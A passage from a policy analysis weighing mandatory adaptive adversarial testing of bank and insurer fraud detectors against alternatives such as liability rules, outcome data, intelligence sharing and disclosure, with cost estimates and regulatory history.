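The British refund rule shows how hard it is to establish a net benefit even with good data. Frontier Economics started with the £73 million fall in scams and subtracted £44 million to £56 million a year in extra costs for firms, which leaves £17 million to £29 million. It then added £18 million for scams that victims hadn't yet reported and subtracted £39 million for growth in scams that send money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover. The result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the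 rule. But it isn't known how much of the growth in scams that send money abroad came from scammers switching to avoid the rule, and a testing mandate would raise the same question about displacement.

A shortage of skilled testers may limit adaptive testing more than money does. Suppose a country has 1,000 firms with fraud detectors, and each firm needs 60 days of testing, as in the earlier motor claims example. One round would take 60,000 working days, or about 270 people for a year, all of whom would need to understand both machine learning and fraud. If the firms use only 50 vendor models, certifiers could spend 60 days testing each model and then five days on each firm's thresholds and rules, for a total of 8,000 days, or about 36 people for a year.

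AI agents could reduce the number further, but this is only a partial answer, because three of the four AI attackers that Google DeepMind compared broke nothing. Almost every classifier would pass cheap testing of that quality.

A fixed price is also hardest on small firms. A €330,000 test costs 1.1% of premiums for an insurer that collects €30 million a year, and about 0.01% for one that collects €3 billion. The refund rule also affected firms unevenly. Most firms' refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but one firm's rose by 2.6%. Regulators could exempt small firms, which would solve the cost problem but wouldn't stop fraudsters from moving to those firms once the tested ones became harder to defraud.

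Leaks are another risk. If twenty insurers share a model, one leaked report could expose them all. Restricting the details to a few people reduces that risk, but buyers then learn less from the certificate.

Hardening a detector can make it stop more honest customers, and a mandate that measured only evasion would reward firms even if this happened. Including a maximum false-positive rate in the requirement is the best remedy and mostly solves the problem. Experience with the refund rule is also mildly reassuring. Frontier found that friction rose mainly for riskier payments, with limited evidence of wider harm, but it listed potentially vulnerable customers among those who faced more friction. A low average false-positive rate can hide a group that suffers most of the delays, and a test with 2,000 honest cases may include too few people from any one group to reveal this.

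Firms will also train their classifiers to pass the test. This is harder with an adaptive test, because a vendor can memorise a fixed list of attacks but not the choices of a tester who reacts to the detector. The vendor can still learn a testing company's habits, or concentrate on the kinds of fraud that count towards the certificate. Some firms told Frontier that work on push payment scams had taken resources from their other fraud controls, although others thought it had improved those controls too. A certifier can reduce these problems, but not remove them, by assigning the testers and varying the kinds of fraud.

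### Certificates that age

Suppose a bank retrains its detector every 13 weeks, and a test takes 10 weeks from freezing the version to signing the certificate. Three weeks after the signing, the certificate describes a version that the bank no longer uses.

Even an unchanged detector gets weaker as attackers' tools improve. Let h be the chance that, in a given quarter, retraining or a new technique creates an attack that would have changed the test result. If h is constant, the chance that the result still holds after k quarters is

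(1 − h)ᵏ.

If h is 10%, that is 66% after one year and 28% after three years, the normal interval between the EU's bank penetration tests. The 10% is a guess. A certifier could estimate h by having new teams with the same budget test successive versions of a few detectors, but nobody appears to have done this for fraud.

Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that full validation before deployment is nearly impossible for models that keep changing, including fraud detectors. It adds that a bank whose slow validation rules keep it from deploying defensive AI faces more risk with fewer tools. The difficulty of full validation applies to fixed tests as much as to adaptive ones, so it gives no reason to prefer a fixed test. The risk from delay is a real objection to requiring a bank to obtain a certificate before it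 releases an update, since the update might be needed to stop a current fraud.

A better rule would let the bank update at once but require it to replay the old attacks after each retraining and repeat the full test every year and after any major change. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the latest draft questionnaire from American insurance regulators includes a question on which changes lead an insurer to approve or validate a model again.

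Triggers based on a firm's change log catch changes to its classifier but not improvements in criminals' tools. Someone outside the firm would have to watch for new methods and suspend certificates when one beats several detectors. That would add to the cost, and criminals might learn from a suspension which detectors are vulnerable.

### What regulators and insurers object to

Regulators have given reasons for not prescribing methods, though they didn't have adaptive tests in mind. When the OCC replaced its guidance on bank models in April 2026, it explained that a practice that works well at one bank may be ineffective at another that has different risks or uses the model differently. In 2025 it had told small banks that the earlier guidance didn't require them to validate models every year. Differences between banks are a good reason not to require a single national list of attacks, but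 a weaker reason not to require adaptive tests, because the testers fit the attack to the detector and a rule could let the attacker's budget vary with the bank's risks.

Insurers have raised more concrete objections to parts of the NAIC's questionnaire, even though, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, it is not a certification programme, a rating system or a new law. The NAIC renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in 2026 to reduce confusion about its purpose.

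The American Council of Life Insurers, in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), asked for stronger confidentiality and for regulators to accept answers that an insurer had given to any state in the past 12 months. It also wanted to exclude algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions. That exclusion might cover a claims model that only advises an adjuster, even though a low score from the model can lead the adjuster to pay a padded bill.

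Trade groups for most kinds of insurance complained in a joint letter that the trial of the questionnaire was optional for regulators but compulsory for companies, had no set duration and could lead to penalties (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, 2025). Blue Cross, an association of health insurers, objected to naming its vendors because this might breach confidentiality agreements (Hall Benefits Law, *Blue Cross Advocates For Less Regulation Of AI By States*, 2026).

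These objections were to answering written questions, so a compulsory attack would presumably meet more resistance. But the complaint about duplicate requests supports certification, because every state could accept one test of a vendor's model. Regulators could ease the fear of penalties by copying the bank tests, which have no pass mark. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a large bank can insist on the right to test a product it buys, but a small insurer may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

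Insurers have also opposed binding law on AI more generally. In 2025 the NAIC asked for views on a model law that states could adopt. Mayer Brown's *Big Data And Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025) reports that many respondents called it premature and hard to keep current as AI changes, while consumer representatives wanted one as a minimum standard. The critics are right about detailed rules, since a law that named today's attack programs would soon be obsolete. A law that required "a competent attacker with a stated budget" would last longer, but regulators would then have to decide who is competent.

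The November 2026 draft questionnaire reflects the bargaining. Legal 500 reports that regulators simplified the question on testing and removed one on proxies, meaning data that stand in for something else. They also added questions on whether an insurer's validators are independent and how it gets enough evidence to monitor a model it has bought. Regulators seem unlikely to require adversarial testing soon, since they have just simplified the question on testing.

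### Could something else work better?

The most direct alternative is to monitor outcomes by counting actual fraud at each firm. This requires no paid attackers, and real criminals make more attempts than any red team could. The PSR (2026) recorded about 438,300 scam claims in 18 months. But publishing the figures may not change much. The regulator had published fraud data for the largest British banking groups since 2023, and Frontier found that firms used it mainly to compare themselves with others. There was no clear sign that customers left the poor performers.

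Outcome data work better when reporting a high fraud rate has consequences, as it does under the EU's limits on card fraud. Even with such consequences, they work badly for insurance claims, because so many padded bills go unnoticed that an insurer with a weak detector could report very little fraud.

Liability has the best evidence behind it, and it lets each firm choose the cheapest way to reduce its losses. *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, by Which?, a British consumer group that campaigned for such protections, takes the results as proof that financial incentives work. But the British rule leaves out payments to crypto exchanges, and estimated scam losses through those rose from £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, although they were already growing before the rule. It also doesn't make online platforms, where 69% of scams by number begin, share the cost of refunds.

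Firms can also share intelligence about fraud. Declined payments at ten banks look unrelated until the banks compare them, and when one insurer discovers a trick, sharing it can protect all the others within days. A red team that tests one firm can do neither. Frontier found three obstacles to sharing data: it becomes valuable only when most firms take part, small firms may pay more than they gain, and efforts to make it compulsory have stalled. Shared reports also cover only frauds that somebody has noticed, so they complement tests that look for new ones.

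Under principles-based supervision, a regulator states the goal and asks each firm to show how it meets it. An examiner can demand an adaptive test from a firm with a history of losses and leave a well-run one alone. No general rule makes that distinction as easily. The approach depends on examiners who know what to ask for and have the power to require it. American bank examiners mostly lack that power under the April guidance, so a bank can decline to be tested.

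For card payments, liability and outcome data together probably achieve most of what an adaptive testing mandate would. Testing would add more for insurance claims, because the insurer already bears the liability and the outcome data are poor.

### Four designs, two firms

The two firms from the earlier calculations show how the designs differ. The card issuer has its own detector and €40 million of fraud a year. The insurer has €30 million of premiums and €1 million of fraud, and shares a vendor's model with 19 others. Testing costs €330,000, as before.

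| Design | Large card issuer | Small insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Universal mandate | Pays under 1% of its fraud losses for a test it may already have reason to run | Pays a third of its fraud losses to test a model it can't repair |
| Mandate for large firms and shared vendors | Same as above | Pays about €24,000 for its share of the vendor's test and a short check of its own rules |
| Tests run by the supervisor | Faces testers it didn't choose, when the supervisor selects it | Rarely selected, but gains if the supervisor tests the vendor |
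| Disclosure of testing | Tells the supervisor and the public what it has done | Can compare vendors before it signs a contract |

A universal mandate is the easiest to write and leaves no exempt firms for fraudsters to move to. But if twenty insurers used the same vendor's model, each would have to pay to test it, and only the vendor could fix the problems the testers found. Some insurers might buy the cheapest test or go back to simple rules that the mandate doesn't cover.

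The tiered design places the duty on shared vendors, where premise 4 is most convincing. The small insurer's €24,000 covers a twentieth of the vendor's test (€16,500) and five days of local work at €1,500 a day, and the insurer recovers this cost if fraud falls by 2.4%. The case is weaker for large issuers because they already bear most of their losses. A mandate would mainly give the supervisor and the public an independent check.

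Setting the threshold for required testing is harder. American bank guidance suggests $30 billion in assets, but assets are a poor measure of exposure to fraud, and a small payment firm may attract a lot of it. The volume of payments a firm screens, or the number of firms that use a vendor's model, would be a better measure. In September 2026, state bank supervisors published a guide to ranking AI uses by risk. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that their framework gives extra scrutiny to AI from third parties. Letting firms rank themselves would be risky. In NAIC's *AI System Evaluation Tools Summary Responses* (2025), regulators said that the process would be based on insurers' own risk assessments for now, so an insurer could rate its claims model as low-risk.

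Insurance supervisors can also oversee insurers more easily than software companies. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* suggests that the NAIC's questionnaire could regulate third parties indirectly. A tiered mandate could do the same by barring insurers above a certain size from using a widely shared model unless the vendor has had it tested. The vendor's smaller customers would benefit from the testing without having to negotiate for it.

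If the supervisor runs the tests, vendors can't choose lenient testers, and one team can compare several detectors using the same methods. The supervisor could also select firms at random, so that each has some reason to prepare even though few are tested in a given year. The large issuer would probably be tested every few years. But supervisors would have to hire scarce specialists, and they would hold working attacks against many firms. As with the bank tests, they would also have to separate the test from any penalty, at least the first time.

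Disclosure is the cheapest design. Each firm or vendor would state whether anyone has attacked its detector adaptively and, if so, the date, the version tested, the testers' knowledge and budget, and who chose them. A firm could answer that nobody has. Disclosure would put little pressure on card issuers, because hardly anyone will choose a card by its fraud tests. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of British consumers knew about the refund rule, which affects them far more directly.

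The small insurer is in a better position to use the information, because it buys the model from a vendor and can ask for the statement before it signs. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) reports that a presentation to American insurance regulators in August 2026 listed an insurer's ability to test, challenge and override third-party systems among the factors that determine its risk. Vendors could still describe a weak test as adaptive, so the statement would need a standard form and a penalty for false entries.

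Disclosure could also come first and a tiered mandate later. If vendors reported their tests for two or three years, and insurers reported fraud losses before and after the repairs, regulators could begin to estimate the saving that premise 5 depends on. Vendors that chose to test would probably be better than average in other ways, so comparing them with the rest would overstate the benefit of testing. To avoid this bias, a supervisor could pay for tests of a random half of the shared models, then compare losses at insurers using the tested models with losses at insurers using the others. Because those losses omit undetected fraud, investigators would also have to check a random sample of paid claims in both groups.
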